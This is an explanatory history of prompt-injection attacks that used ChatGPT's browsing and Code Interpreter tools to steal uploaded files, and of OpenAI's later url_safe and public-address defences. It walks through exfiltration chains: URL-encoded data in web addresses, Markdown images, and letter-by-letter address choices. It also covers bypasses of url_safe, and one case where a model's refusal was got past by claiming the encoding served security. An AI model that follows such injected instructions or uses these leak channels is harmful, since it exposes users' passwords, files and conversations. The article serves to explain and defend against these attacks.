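# Prompt injection and the theft of uploaded files from ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, November 2023

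## ChatGPT's file tools and prompt injection before November 2023

In November 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions on a web page could make OpenAI's ChatGPT read a user's uploaded files and send their contents to a stranger's server. Avram Piltch, editor-in-chief of the technology site Tom's Hardware, tested the attack and confirmed that it worked. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole*, programmers were most at risk because the files they gave ChatGPT could hold passwords and API keys, the strings of characters that let one program log in to another.

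The attack needed Code Interpreter to hold the uploaded files, a tool to read web pages, and prompt injection, a weakness in language models that researchers had known about since 2022.

### Code Interpreter and the browsing tool

A language model by itself only produces text. In March 2023 OpenAI began attaching tools to the model behind ChatGPT. The model writes a request, and a separate program carries it out and returns the result as text. Code Interpreter, one of these tools, lets the model write and run Python on uploaded files. The browsing tool fetches a web page and passes its text to the model.

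When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the file goes to the `/mnt/data` folder in the sandbox, an isolated Linux environment on OpenAI's servers. The model writes Python code to open the file, the sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output before writing more code or answering the user. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park traced how the sandbox works through tests for the security firm Trend Micro during 2024. When a chat first needs the sandbox, a container (a sealed-off Linux system) starts up. A small web server inside it receives the user's files and the model's code, and a Jupyter kernel, the engine behind many data scientists' Python notebooks, runs the code.

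According to OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, the session lasts as long as the chat, up to a time limit. Any code the model writes later in the chat can therefore still access a file uploaded at the start.

OpenAI gave that code no internet access because it worried that programs written by a model could have side effects in the real world. It accepted that this made the tool less useful, calling the restriction "the right initial tradeoff". The restriction has mostly lasted. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that code in the sandbox still could not make general requests to outside servers, although by then it could download software packages through a controlled channel.

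A firewall of this kind stops code from sending data out, but it doesn't control what the model does with the data. Anything a program in the sandbox prints becomes part of the model's input, and the model can copy that text into its answer or into a request to another tool.

The browsing tool did have internet access, but it could make only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page, and could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks.

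OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how the two tools reached the public over 2023:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Browsing and Code Interpreter open to a first group from a waitlist |
| 12 May | Browsing starts reaching all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, as a beta |
| 3 July | OpenAI switches browsing off, because ChatGPT would sometimes reproduce a page's full text on request |
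| 6 July | Code Interpreter starts reaching all Plus subscribers |
| 28 August | OpenAI now calls Code Interpreter "Advanced Data Analysis" |
| 27 September | Browsing returns for Plus subscribers |
| 17 October | Browsing leaves beta |

The notes have no entry for the change that mattered most to Rehberger's attack, which was the merging of browsing and file analysis into one chat. Through most of October, the two were separate choices in a menu. The upload button appeared only after the user had picked Advanced Data Analysis, as The Decoder's *GPT-4 evolves into a more flexible supermodel with OpenAI's latest ChatGPT update* explained. On 29 October, subscribers began posting about a new version that combined the tools, and *OpenAI Teaches ChatGPT to Read PDFs and Pick Tools Without Being Asked* (2023) reported it the next day. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT is combining its different abilities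 into a single Voltron-style chat* (2023) printed the notice these users saw: "Access to Browsing, Advanced Data Analysis, and DALL-E is now automatic." (DALL-E is OpenAI's image generator.) OpenAI officially announced the change on 6 November, in a paragraph near the end of *Introducing GPTs* (2023). Rehberger's post about the danger, reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise*, is dated four days later.

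A single chat could now include both a stranger's web page and a user's private file, and the model selected which tool to use and when. Under the old menu, an attacker would probably have had to put hostile text in the uploaded file itself or in something the user pasted.

### Why a model can follow orders from a web page

ChatGPT combines OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's messages and any tool results into a single text, and the model generates what should come next. Labels mark the source of each part, but the model has learned to follow them only from examples, and nothing enforces them the way a computer enforces file permissions. If a fetched page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out.

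Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a language model treats as instructions. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, attributes it to mixing trusted and untrusted data in one prompt, and credits the AI security company Preamble with discovering it. Preamble writes in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and did not disclose it publicly until 22 September. By then Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which text given to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, made it abandon its assigned task. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events and names Jon Cefalu as the first person to report the problem.

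Willison named the problem "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in a blog post that discussed Goodside's examples. He later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term on 13 May of that year. One test in the post asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that consisted of an instruction to reply "LOL" and then repeat the whole prompt. GPT-3 followed the instruction. The post also shows a real case involving a Twitter bot set up to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. A user asked it in a tweet for its original instructions, and it posted them.

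Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model doesn't allow this separation, because it receives both as ordinary language. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In December 2024, Rehberger wrote that there was still no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time.

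In these first examples the person typing was usually the attacker, so the damage was mostly to the maker of the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which the person typing is the victim. The attacker puts instructions in material that someone else's chatbot is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email. In their tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, invisible text on a page changed the chatbot's behaviour. They compared processing untrusted text with running arbitrary code, and listed stealing credentials, personal information and chat sessions among the likely uses of such attacks. They also observed that an attacker might not have to script every step, because a capable model could work out the details from a stated goal.

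OpenAI reported in its March 2023 announcement of the tools that its red teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system before its release, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent email.

### How a web address carries data

To steal something by this route, an attacker also needs a way to get it out of the chat. A web address will do. Everything before the question mark in an address says which server to contact and what to ask it for. Everything after it is extra information for that server, and can be any text at all once URL-encoding has replaced the characters that addresses do not allow. The sentence "Lunch is at noon" fits into an address like this:

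`https://example.com/log?note=Lunch%20is%20at%20noon`

Each `%20` stands for a space. Whoever runs the server at that address can record every request it receives and so read the sentence. The request delivers the message regardless of what the server sends back, so the browsing tool could still send data out even though it was limited to GET requests.

ChatGPT offered two ways to trigger such a request, neither of which passed through the sandbox firewall. The model could have a browsing tool fetch the address, or it could include a Markdown image in its answer, a short text code that makes the chat window load a picture from a given address. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog about the same flaw in Microsoft's chatbot, describes the second route. The model writes the code, the chat window turns it into an ordinary web image, and the browser on the user's own computer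 contacts the server to load it, without the user clicking anything.

### The warnings of April and May 2023

At the end of March 2023, Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found a way to send data out of ChatGPT through images. His *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described an attack that began with copying and pasting. A script on the attacker's page adds hidden instructions to any text a visitor copies. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT without reading it closely, the instructions make ChatGPT end its answer with a transparent one-pixel image whose address contains something from the conversation. They can also make it add such an image to every later answer. In one demonstration, Samoilenko's server received code that ChatGPT had just corrected, and in another, the user's next questions one by one. Willison (2023) linked to the work under the same title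 on 14 April and called it ingenious.

Samoilenko acknowledged that the attack was unreliable. ChatGPT's answers varied between runs, the earlier topic of the chat affected the result, and a slow reply could expose the attack because the user would see the odd text appear on screen. Prompts and code were easy to extract, but he wrote that passwords and API keys were "very difficult", although the code in his own demonstration contained a password. An attacker who steals whole files gets any passwords in them without having to ask for them specifically. He thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from displaying Markdown images at all.

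Rehberger independently found the same flaw a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. According to his post the following month, *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied that displaying the images was a feature and that it planned no change. He had argued that plugins, the add-ons OpenAI was then introducing, would let an attacker exploit the flaw remotely. In the post, he demonstrated this with WebPilot, a plugin that reads web pages. A hostile page took over the chat and sent out text the user had typed earlier, including the made-up secret "TooManySecrets123". OpenAI did not begin to address the image problem until December 2023, according to an update Willison added to his April note.

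By 19 May Rehberger had gone further and extracted data from an email. The victim had enabled two plugins, WebPilot and Zapier, and Zapier could read the user's Gmail. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the attack. The user asks ChatGPT to visit a page containing instructions that make it fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarise it in 20 words, URL-encode the summary and add it to an address on the attacker's server. WebPilot then loads that address, which sends the summary to the attacker. The attack used no images, so a ban on Markdown images would not have stopped it. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of private data being stolen through ChatGPT plugins.

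Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate access, here to the mailbox, on behalf of someone who has none. Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions. The user had to be logged in to do so, because otherwise an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to follow the confirmation link too. This protected Zapier's users, but any other plugin with access to private data needed its own fix.

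Piltch tried several of these attacks for Tom's Hardware the same month, with less consistent results. For his first article, *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, he repeated an experiment in which Rehberger had added instructions to a video's transcript. A plugin called VoxScript passed the transcript to ChatGPT, which followed the instructions about 20 percent of the time, and only when they were to tell a joke or quote the lyrics of a song used in a well-known internet prank. Instructions to print particular words failed, and the attack also failed when a rival plugin read the same transcripts.

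A week later, Tom's Hardware published *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. Piltch copied one of the site's articles, added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii at the end, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. ChatGPT summarised it correctly, then started the Expedia plugin without asking permission and offered three flights. Samoilenko's copy-and-paste trick also inserted a link to an outside site into ChatGPT's answers, and the link kept reappearing in later ones.

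The one-pixel image did not work for Piltch. ChatGPT refused to insert it, both with plugins and with the browsing tool, and told him that doing so was unsafe. This refusal was not reliable protection, because it came from the model, whose answers vary between attempts, and OpenAI had not stopped the chat window from loading images. Piltch thought that someone might find another way to use the image. He estimated that ChatGPT followed injected instructions half the time or less, but added that even one success in ten would be enough for a thief working at scale.

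## How a web page could take uploaded files, and what the tests showed

Six months after those tests, on 10 November 2023, Rehberger posted a message on X, formerly Twitter. He called it a good opportunity to raise awareness of prompt injection and exfiltration, and joked, "I'm lazy, paste in this URL in your ChatGPT and send it to me." The message, as reproduced by Windows Central, does not mention uploaded files. Most of the public detail about the attack comes from Piltch, who built his own version and described it for Tom's Hardware in *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*, and from the outlets that retold his article.

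The following month, Rehberger (2023) summarized the attack on Code Interpreter in one line of *New Important Instructions*, the slides for a talk at a hacker congress in Germany. The sequence was prompt injection, then remote code execution, then exfiltration. Remote code execution usually means that an attacker runs code of their choosing on somebody else's computer, which here was the sandbox that held the user's files.

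### From the upload to the encoded text

The victim first had to upload a file, which at the time required a ChatGPT Plus subscription. Piltch used a text file with a fake API key and password, made to look like an environment variables file. Such files list settings that a program reads when it starts, and programmers often keep login details in them. TechRadar said people commonly left such secrets in the files they gave ChatGPT. Replacing real keys with dummy ones before uploading would have protected the keys, but not the rest of the file.

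Next, the victim had to paste the address of a hostile page into the chat. The page's instructions worked only on the files of whoever pasted the address, so an attacker could not pick a stranger and take that person's files. Piltch's page showed a weather forecast, which would have given visitors a reason to ask ChatGPT about it, and carried the attack's instructions in the background. Keeping private files and unfamiliar pages in separate chats would have helped, but not completely, because until May 2024 a user's custom GPTs could reach files from that user's other chats, as Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation* showed.

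ChatGPT then had to load the page and follow the instructions on it. *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, demonstrates that text on a page could make ChatGPT start the image generator, or add and delete the memories it kept about the user. Rehberger estimated that these demonstrations worked close to 100 percent of the time, with instructions in fairly ordinary language. OpenAI had added some protection by then, and his older demonstrations no longer worked, but minor wording changes got around it.

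The post also lists measures that could break the chain at this point:

- ChatGPT could stop starting powerful tools automatically once a chat contains text from an outsider.
- It could label such text and track where it goes, so that the user sees how far to trust the chat.
- The browsing tool could return condensed text from Bing's index without connecting to the live page, which would give an attacker less control over what the model reads.
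- A second model could check whether the result still fits what the user asked for.

OpenAI later took steps to separate the reading of web pages from the user's private data. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, found that ChatGPT had begun passing web pages to a second model with no access to the user's memories or context. Injected text could still manipulate the second model, but that model had no private data to leak. The separation is incomplete because ChatGPT reads the second model's output.

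In November 2023, the same model that read a web page could also run code on the uploaded files. The instructions in Piltch's test told ChatGPT to take all the data from those files. An attacker would not have needed to know the file names, because ChatGPT ran Linux commands, including those that list a folder's contents. The sandbox had no basis for blocking any of this, because code that opens a file to steal its data looks the same as code that opens it to make a chart, and only the origin of the request differs. A useful check would therefore have had to come before the code ran, such as asking the user whether to carry out a request from a web page.

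The code then turned the contents into one long line of URL-encoded text. In the email theft of May 2023, the model had summarised and encoded the message itself, without Python. Code Interpreter made this step more reliable because a Python program can encode a file exactly. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) similarly found that, in another leak, ChatGPT made mistakes when it had to work out what to send by itself and did much better when it used Python to do so.

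The encoded text still had to get from the program's output into a web address, probably by the model copying it. That should make long files harder to steal than short ones. A key and a password fill a line or two, while a large spreadsheet would need a very long address or many requests. None of the published accounts gives an upper limit on file size.

### Two ways out of the chat

In some of Piltch's sessions, ChatGPT contacted his server itself. In others, it only produced a link with the file's contents in the address, and no data was sent until Piltch clicked it.

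None of the accounts names the tool that made ChatGPT's own request, but we can infer that it was probably the browsing tool. The sandbox's firewall, which Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* also describes, should have blocked any request from the Python code. In the earlier email theft, in May, one plugin both read the hostile page and sent the data, as Willison pointed out.

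Later work fits this reading. For the 2024 leak, Schwartzman instructed ChatGPT to open the addresses with its web tool, not Python. Yang, Na and Choi reported that in a February 2026 test, ChatGPT's web tool still sent made-up personal data to their server in a web address (*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, 2026).

The data could also have left through a hidden channel that Check Point Research found out of the sandbox, but Piltch's instructions called for URL-encoded text, which suggests an ordinary web request. Another possibility is the Markdown image trick that Samoilenko published in the spring. It still worked in November, but no account of Piltch's tests mentions an image.

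Rehberger recommends that an application show the user what a tool is about to do, and with which data, before the tool acts. ChatGPT began doing this for custom GPTs that connect to outside services, with an approval box that shows the destination and the data and lets the user refuse. For ordinary browsing in 2024, Schwartzman found only a small box above the answer showing that ChatGPT had opened an address. The user could click the box to see the address, but ChatGPT had already sent the data.

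A user who read the link's address before clicking might have noticed the password in it, though a link's visible words can hide its address. Rehberger describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024, that even a careful reader would have missed. A hostile email made Copilot fetch sensitive information from the user's inbox and put it in a link as invisible characters. The user still had to click the link for the theft to work, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links.

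A link can also send data without a click. Programs such as Slack, Discord and Teams open the links in messages to build previews. If a user had copied ChatGPT's answer into one of these programs, building the preview could have sent the data. Piltch did not test this, as far as the accounts show.

### Results over several days

Piltch tried the attack repeatedly over several days. Sometimes the fake key and password arrived at his server. In some sessions ChatGPT would not load the page. In others it loaded the page but refused to send data from the file, or gave only the link. The attack also worked after he had uploaded a .csv file, the plain-text format for spreadsheets, so the danger was not limited to programmers testing code.

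The refusals came at different steps in the attack, which suggests that no fixed rule was blocking it. A rule against sending file contents to outside addresses would have stopped every attempt at the same step. More likely, the model treated the request as unsafe in some attempts but not in others, as with the one-pixel images in May. A failure to load the page is harder to interpret, because browsing could also fail for reasons unrelated to security.

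Piltch's tests showed that the theft was possible on an ordinary paid account, but not reliable. He published no success rate, so it is unclear whether an attacker would have succeeded in most attempts or only a few.

Researchers have since measured such rates on other systems. *CIBER* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents that write and run code, found that indirect prompt injection succeeded 71.8 percent of the time on average. Direct injection, in which the hostile text comes in the user's own message, succeeded 59.4 percent of the time. *CIBER* attributes the success of indirect injection to agents trusting retrieved material and mistaking it for a valid command from the user. These were not tests of ChatGPT, so they can't supply the missing 2023 figure, but they suggest that successful attacks through retrieved material need not be rare.

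A single success rate for ChatGPT would have had limited value, because the rate depends so much on the injection's wording. Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of wording on a ChatGPT model in 2026. One worked in 121 of 168 attempts and the other in 4 of 136. Piltch tried the attack and some variations, but a determined thief could have kept rewriting the page until the attack worked well.

### How likely a real theft was

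The danger was arguably small. The victim needed a paid account, a file worth stealing, and a reason to paste the address of a malicious page into a chat that had access to the file. The model then had to follow the page's instructions, and often the victim also had to click a link. Each condition reduced the number of possible victims, and an attacker had little control over most of these conditions.

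Piltch accepted that the attack needed these conditions and gave two replies. The first was that the page need not look suspicious or belong to the attacker. Somebody could tamper with a site the user already trusted, or talk the user into pasting an address. This answers the objection about the pasted address fairly well, since the browsing tool was meant for reading web pages, and a person who had uploaded sales figures might naturally ask ChatGPT to compare them with numbers on a public site. But tampering with a site takes more work than creating one, and the attack would still need the click and could still fail if the model refused.

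His second reply was that the hole should not exist, however far-fetched an attack might seem. This claim concerns what OpenAI owed its users and doesn't make a theft more likely. But it has some force, because a user who uploads a file and asks about the weather has not agreed to send the file anywhere, and has no way of knowing that the question puts the file at risk. Microsoft's repair of the Copilot flaw shows that at least one large company thought a flaw was worth fixing even if exploiting it required a click.

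The attack was a weak way to steal a particular person's files, because it depended on that person's habits and on a model that might refuse. An attacker who would accept anyone's password could leave instructions on a busy web page and wait, which is why Piltch had written in May that even rare successes would be enough.

None of the coverage reports a real theft by this method, but that is only weak evidence that none took place. The victim would have seen little more than a notice that ChatGPT had opened a page, and the stolen text would have been recorded on someone else's server. None of the coverage quotes a response from OpenAI either. Rehberger's December slides list ChatGPT as "won't fix", but the entry refers to Markdown images, not to the theft of files.

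### How the press reported it

TechRadar gave the fullest account of Piltch's set-up and made clear that only the person who pasted the address was at risk. It described the uploaded files as instructions for ChatGPT, but in Piltch's tests they held data, and the injected instructions were on the web page. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Has A Scary Security Risk After New Update*, a brief summary of another outlet's story, noted that the attack needed specific conditions and that prompt injection had been a known weakness in ChatGPT for some time. Windows Central also mentioned particular conditions but specified only the paid subscription.

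All three stories left out the failed attempts and the fact that the user sometimes had to click a link. TechRadar wrote that if a page contained instructions to send the files to an outside server, ChatGPT "will do just that". A reader who saw only these stories would have thought the attack far more reliable than Piltch found it. The story also reached security professionals through a SANS Internet Storm Center podcast episode, *MSIX to Redline; ChatGPT Code Interpreter vuln; Aruba and Netty Vulns; HARArmor*, which listed it alongside flaws in conventional network software.

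Windows Central added its own claim that running the code in a sandbox "heightens the chances of hackers maliciously accessing your data". Code Interpreter as a feature did raise the risk, because a ChatGPT that could not store files or run code would have had less to steal and no exact way to encode it. But the sandbox's isolation lowered the risk. Without its firewall, an injected program could have sent the files straight to the attacker's server, without the browsing tool or a click. OODA Loop made a related mistake when it called the sandbox vulnerable to prompt injection. The injection works on the model, which runs outside the sandbox and sends it code.

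OpenAI did not treat running code in the sandbox as a flaw. Its rules for rewarding people who report security problems, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI public bug bounty*, exclude it as "an intended product feature". Only code that ran outside the sandbox would count. A commenter who had helped work on the feature wrote, under the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter*, that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was meant as a security boundary and that there was "nothing private or sensitive there".

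That reasoning holds when a user explores their own sandbox, where the only secrets would be OpenAI's. In Piltch's tests, the sandbox contained a user's password and the instructions came from a stranger's web page.

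## OpenAI's checks on outgoing web addresses, 2023 to 2026

Three days after his post on X, Rehberger reported another way to steal from ChatGPT users, this time with a custom GPT, a shareable version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions. His GPT, named "The Thief", offered a game of tic-tac-toe but first prompted the player for an email address and a password. It then sent them to Rehberger's server through a hidden Markdown image. The theft needed no hostile web page, because Rehberger had written the GPT's instructions himself.

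OpenAI screened custom GPTs before their makers could share them. According to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, the screening rejected a first version that contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", then accepted the GPT after a quick rewording. Rehberger reported it on 13 November 2023. The report was marked "Not Applicable" two days later, and he got no reply to two further inquiries. He published his findings on 12 December, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*.

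The first visible defence appeared about a week later. Rehberger had demonstrated The Thief on a volunteer, whose conversation reached his server. The next day, ChatGPT was checking image addresses before loading them. The timing suggests that his publication had some effect, but OpenAI had not explained the change, and Rehberger was not certain that it was meant as a fix.

### How url_safe worked at first

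Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a new check on Markdown images in the model's answers. Before loading an image, the chat window sent the image's web address to a service on OpenAI's servers called `url_safe`. The service replied `{"safe":false}` to a web address on Rehberger's server that had an email address attached. The chat window then left the image out, and his server received no request.

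This blocked one way for data to leave, through images in the web version of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not present it as a fix for the theft of uploaded files, and it would not have been one, because in Piltch's tests the data left through a request ChatGPT made itself or a link he clicked, and `url_safe` at first covered neither.

The check was incomplete even for images. Rehberger made 36 addresses on his server, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them still loaded. The address ending in `a.png` passed while the one ending in `d.png` failed, and he could not tell why. He sent the word "hi" to his server as two separate images. This was slow and easier to notice than a single image, and OpenAI could have spotted it in its logs. He suggested that ChatGPT load only one image per answer, or a handful at most.

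The iPhone app had no check. OpenAI's server made the decision, but the chat window had to request it and act on it, so OpenAI needed to build that step into each app separately. Rehberger thought running the whole check on the server would be better because it would protect every app at once.

Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the measure "half-baked". He objected that OpenAI checked outside images one by one instead of blocking them all. He expected attackers to get data past the filter by hiding it in file names or in the first part of an address.

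Microsoft had chosen a simpler defense for Bing Chat in May 2023, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts. It used a Content-Security-Policy, in which a website sends the browser a list of the places its pages may load content from. The browser enforces the list for every image, whatever the model writes, and researchers can read it. Such a block presumably keeps some useful pictures out of answers, but it leaves no case-by-case decisions for an attacker to probe. Rehberger's nine images got through because OpenAI's check made such decisions.

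### What the browsing tool would open

By June 2024, the browsing tool had a different restriction. Schwartzman found that ChatGPT 4 and 4o would open an address that appeared in the prompt but refused if they first had to insert the user's data into it. For example, they would visit `site.com/ZZZ`, but would not replace `ZZZ` with the user's age and then visit the page.

That restriction should have stopped the request ChatGPT made in Piltch's tests, because the address had to include the contents of a file. Schwartzman does not say when OpenAI introduced the restriction. It may not have existed in November 2023, or it may have worked only some of the time, which would fit Piltch's mixed results.

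Data still leaked, because ChatGPT could choose which address to open. Inside a long piece of code, Schwartzman hid one address for each age bracket, with instructions to open the one that matched the user. The server's owner could tell the user's age bracket from the page ChatGPT requested, even though ChatGPT hadn't altered the address. ChatGPT could infer the user's age from a remark about finishing school or retiring, so the user didn't need to have stated it.

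A second version sent longer values. ChatGPT would also open a shortened form of any listed address, so the length of the shortened address could stand for a digit. Schwartzman used this to send a postal code, with one address for each digit. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so each prompt could leak at most ten characters, enough for a postal code or a short password but far too few for a spreadsheet.

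Schwartzman reported the problem through OpenAI's bug-reporting programme, but his report was judged not applicable. He recommended that ChatGPT ask users to confirm before it opens any link, or refuse to open links when the prompt contains pasted text.

### Gaps and repairs in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI extended `url_safe` over the following two years, but unevenly. In 2024 the Mac desktop app still lacked it. Tenable found that the check had expanded to most addresses in an answer, including ordinary links, and that its result seemed to depend on how trustworthy the site was, whether the address carried extra data, and the topic of the conversation.

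In December 2024 Tenable told OpenAI that attackers could bypass `url_safe` because it trusted every address on one large search engine's site. The search engine's result links redirect to other sites, so an attacker could get a page listed there and use the trusted link to reach it. An attacker could not add stolen data to these links, so Tenable prepared a separate page for each letter and used the links to those pages to spell out the data. Tenable's 2025 advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, records five requests for a status update between January and March and lists the problem as unresolved.

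Rehberger found a more damaging version. The trusted sites included Microsoft's cloud storage service, where anyone can open an account and log the addresses that other people's computers request from it. An attacker could put the data straight into an image address there, without spelling it out, and read it in the account's logs. *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, on Embrace The Red, describes how he used this method to extract a user's recent conversations. He had reported the problem in October 2024, but OpenAI had not fixed it when he published in 2025.

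By then he had noticed that the `url_safe` request no longer appeared in the browser, a sign that OpenAI was reworking the check. Around August 2025, OpenAI made changes that stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. But Tenable reported in November that several of its own demonstrations still worked with ChatGPT 5.

All of this concerned what ChatGPT displayed. *ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware, showed that Deep Research, one of ChatGPT's newer tools, could open almost any web address by itself. Deep Research spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. If the user had connected a Gmail account, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and wait for the user to request a report on the inbox. Deep Research then copied a name and home address from another email into a web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers,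 so the user saw nothing and an employer's security software could not intercept it.

The model refused Radware's first, direct requests, and sometimes left out the personal data even after agreeing to open the address. Radware got past this by telling it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security, and the final version of the email worked every time. Radware saw no limit on the addresses Deep Research could open, although Schwartzman had found one in ordinary chats a year earlier. OpenAI had apparently not carried that protection over to the new tool. Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

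OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from altering addresses at all. Radware got around this with a method that Rehberger had tried on images in 2023 and Schwartzman on the browsing tool in 2024. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email containing a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses one after another, and numbered copies of each address kept the characters in order. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, eighteen months after its programme turned away Schwartzman's report of the same basic weakness. *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) explains that, after the fix, ChatGPT opened a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat.

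### The public-address rule of January 2026

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI published a general rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether a crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, without access to users' chats or accounts. An address it has recorded is therefore unlikely to contain anything private from the current conversation.

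If the address matches, ChatGPT may open the page or show the image. If it doesn't, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. According to Embrace The Red, an address the user enters directly also counts as safe for that chat.

OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites but said it would not be enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, as Tenable had shown, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them. The new rule also deals with Rehberger's storage account, because it checks whether the address itself is new, regardless of who owns the site.

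The rule would block the crucial request in Piltch's test. The address was his server's name followed by the URL-encoded contents of the victim's file. No crawler could have seen it, because it did not exist until ChatGPT put it together. ChatGPT could no longer open it unprompted, and anyone who clicked the link would first see a warning, though a user in a hurry might still click through.

The rule would not affect the earlier steps of the attack. The user has pasted the address of the weather page, so the rule allows ChatGPT to open it, and it does not prevent the model from following the page's instructions or running code on the files. OpenAI says the rule is meant to stop ChatGPT from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself", and does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The rule also does not cover the hidden channel out of the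 sandbox, which ran through DNS, the system that looks up the names of websites.

### How much a choice of addresses can carry

An attacker can still leak data through addresses that the crawler has recorded. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 recorded pages already, enough to represent every letter and digit, and could assign meanings to thousands more. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak in its technical paper.

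Its size is simple to calculate. If ChatGPT may open any of N addresses, each visit tells the attacker which one it picked, and that conveys log₂ N bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a choice among 16 addresses is worth four bits.) A secret of K bits takes K ÷ log₂ N visits, rounded up. For a 128-bit key:

| Permitted addresses | Bits per visit | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
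| 9, as many as passed Rehberger's first test | 3.17 | 41 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 36, one for each letter and digit | 5.17 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 13 |

Whole files are much harder to steal this way. A 100-kilobyte spreadsheet contains 800,000 bits, so even with 1,024 addresses to choose from, ChatGPT would have to make 80,000 visits. The rule therefore protects large files well but is least effective for the short keys and passwords that made programmers' files worth stealing.

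Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. This would help a great deal against an attacker with a short list of addresses. An attacker with 16 addresses could use each only once, and the order of the visits could convey at most about 44 bits, because 16 items can be arranged in roughly 2⁴⁴ ways. It would make almost no difference against an attacker with 1,024 addresses, since visits to 13 different pages would still be enough. A cap on visits, like the limit of ten per prompt that Schwartzman encountered, would slow down both attackers.

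Rehberger considered the problem unsolved but called the rule "a significant improvement". He still worried that an OpenAI developer building a new feature might not know about the check and so leave it out. The earlier cases of the Mac app and Deep Research support this concern. So does the leak that Yang and colleagues found in ChatGPT's web tool in February 2026, which the rule as published should have prevented.

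Later results are more encouraging. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether text from outsiders could make AI agents reveal a secret they had been told to protect. A model accessed directly through OpenAI's API leaked the secret in up to 100 percent of trials, while ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT and did not attribute the result to any particular safeguard, so it is unclear whether the address rule prevented leaks. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6 percent.

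### Images in 2026, and a stricter setting

In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT was still loading images supplied by strangers' web pages. *ChatGPhish*, by the security company Permiso, describes tests in which someone asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added a fake account alert with a link or picture supplied by the attacker. The picture loaded automatically, which sent the attacker's server the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the type of browser and the time the answer appeared. The picture could also be a QR code leading to a fraudulent site, which the user would open on a phone, where any protection on the computer would not apply.

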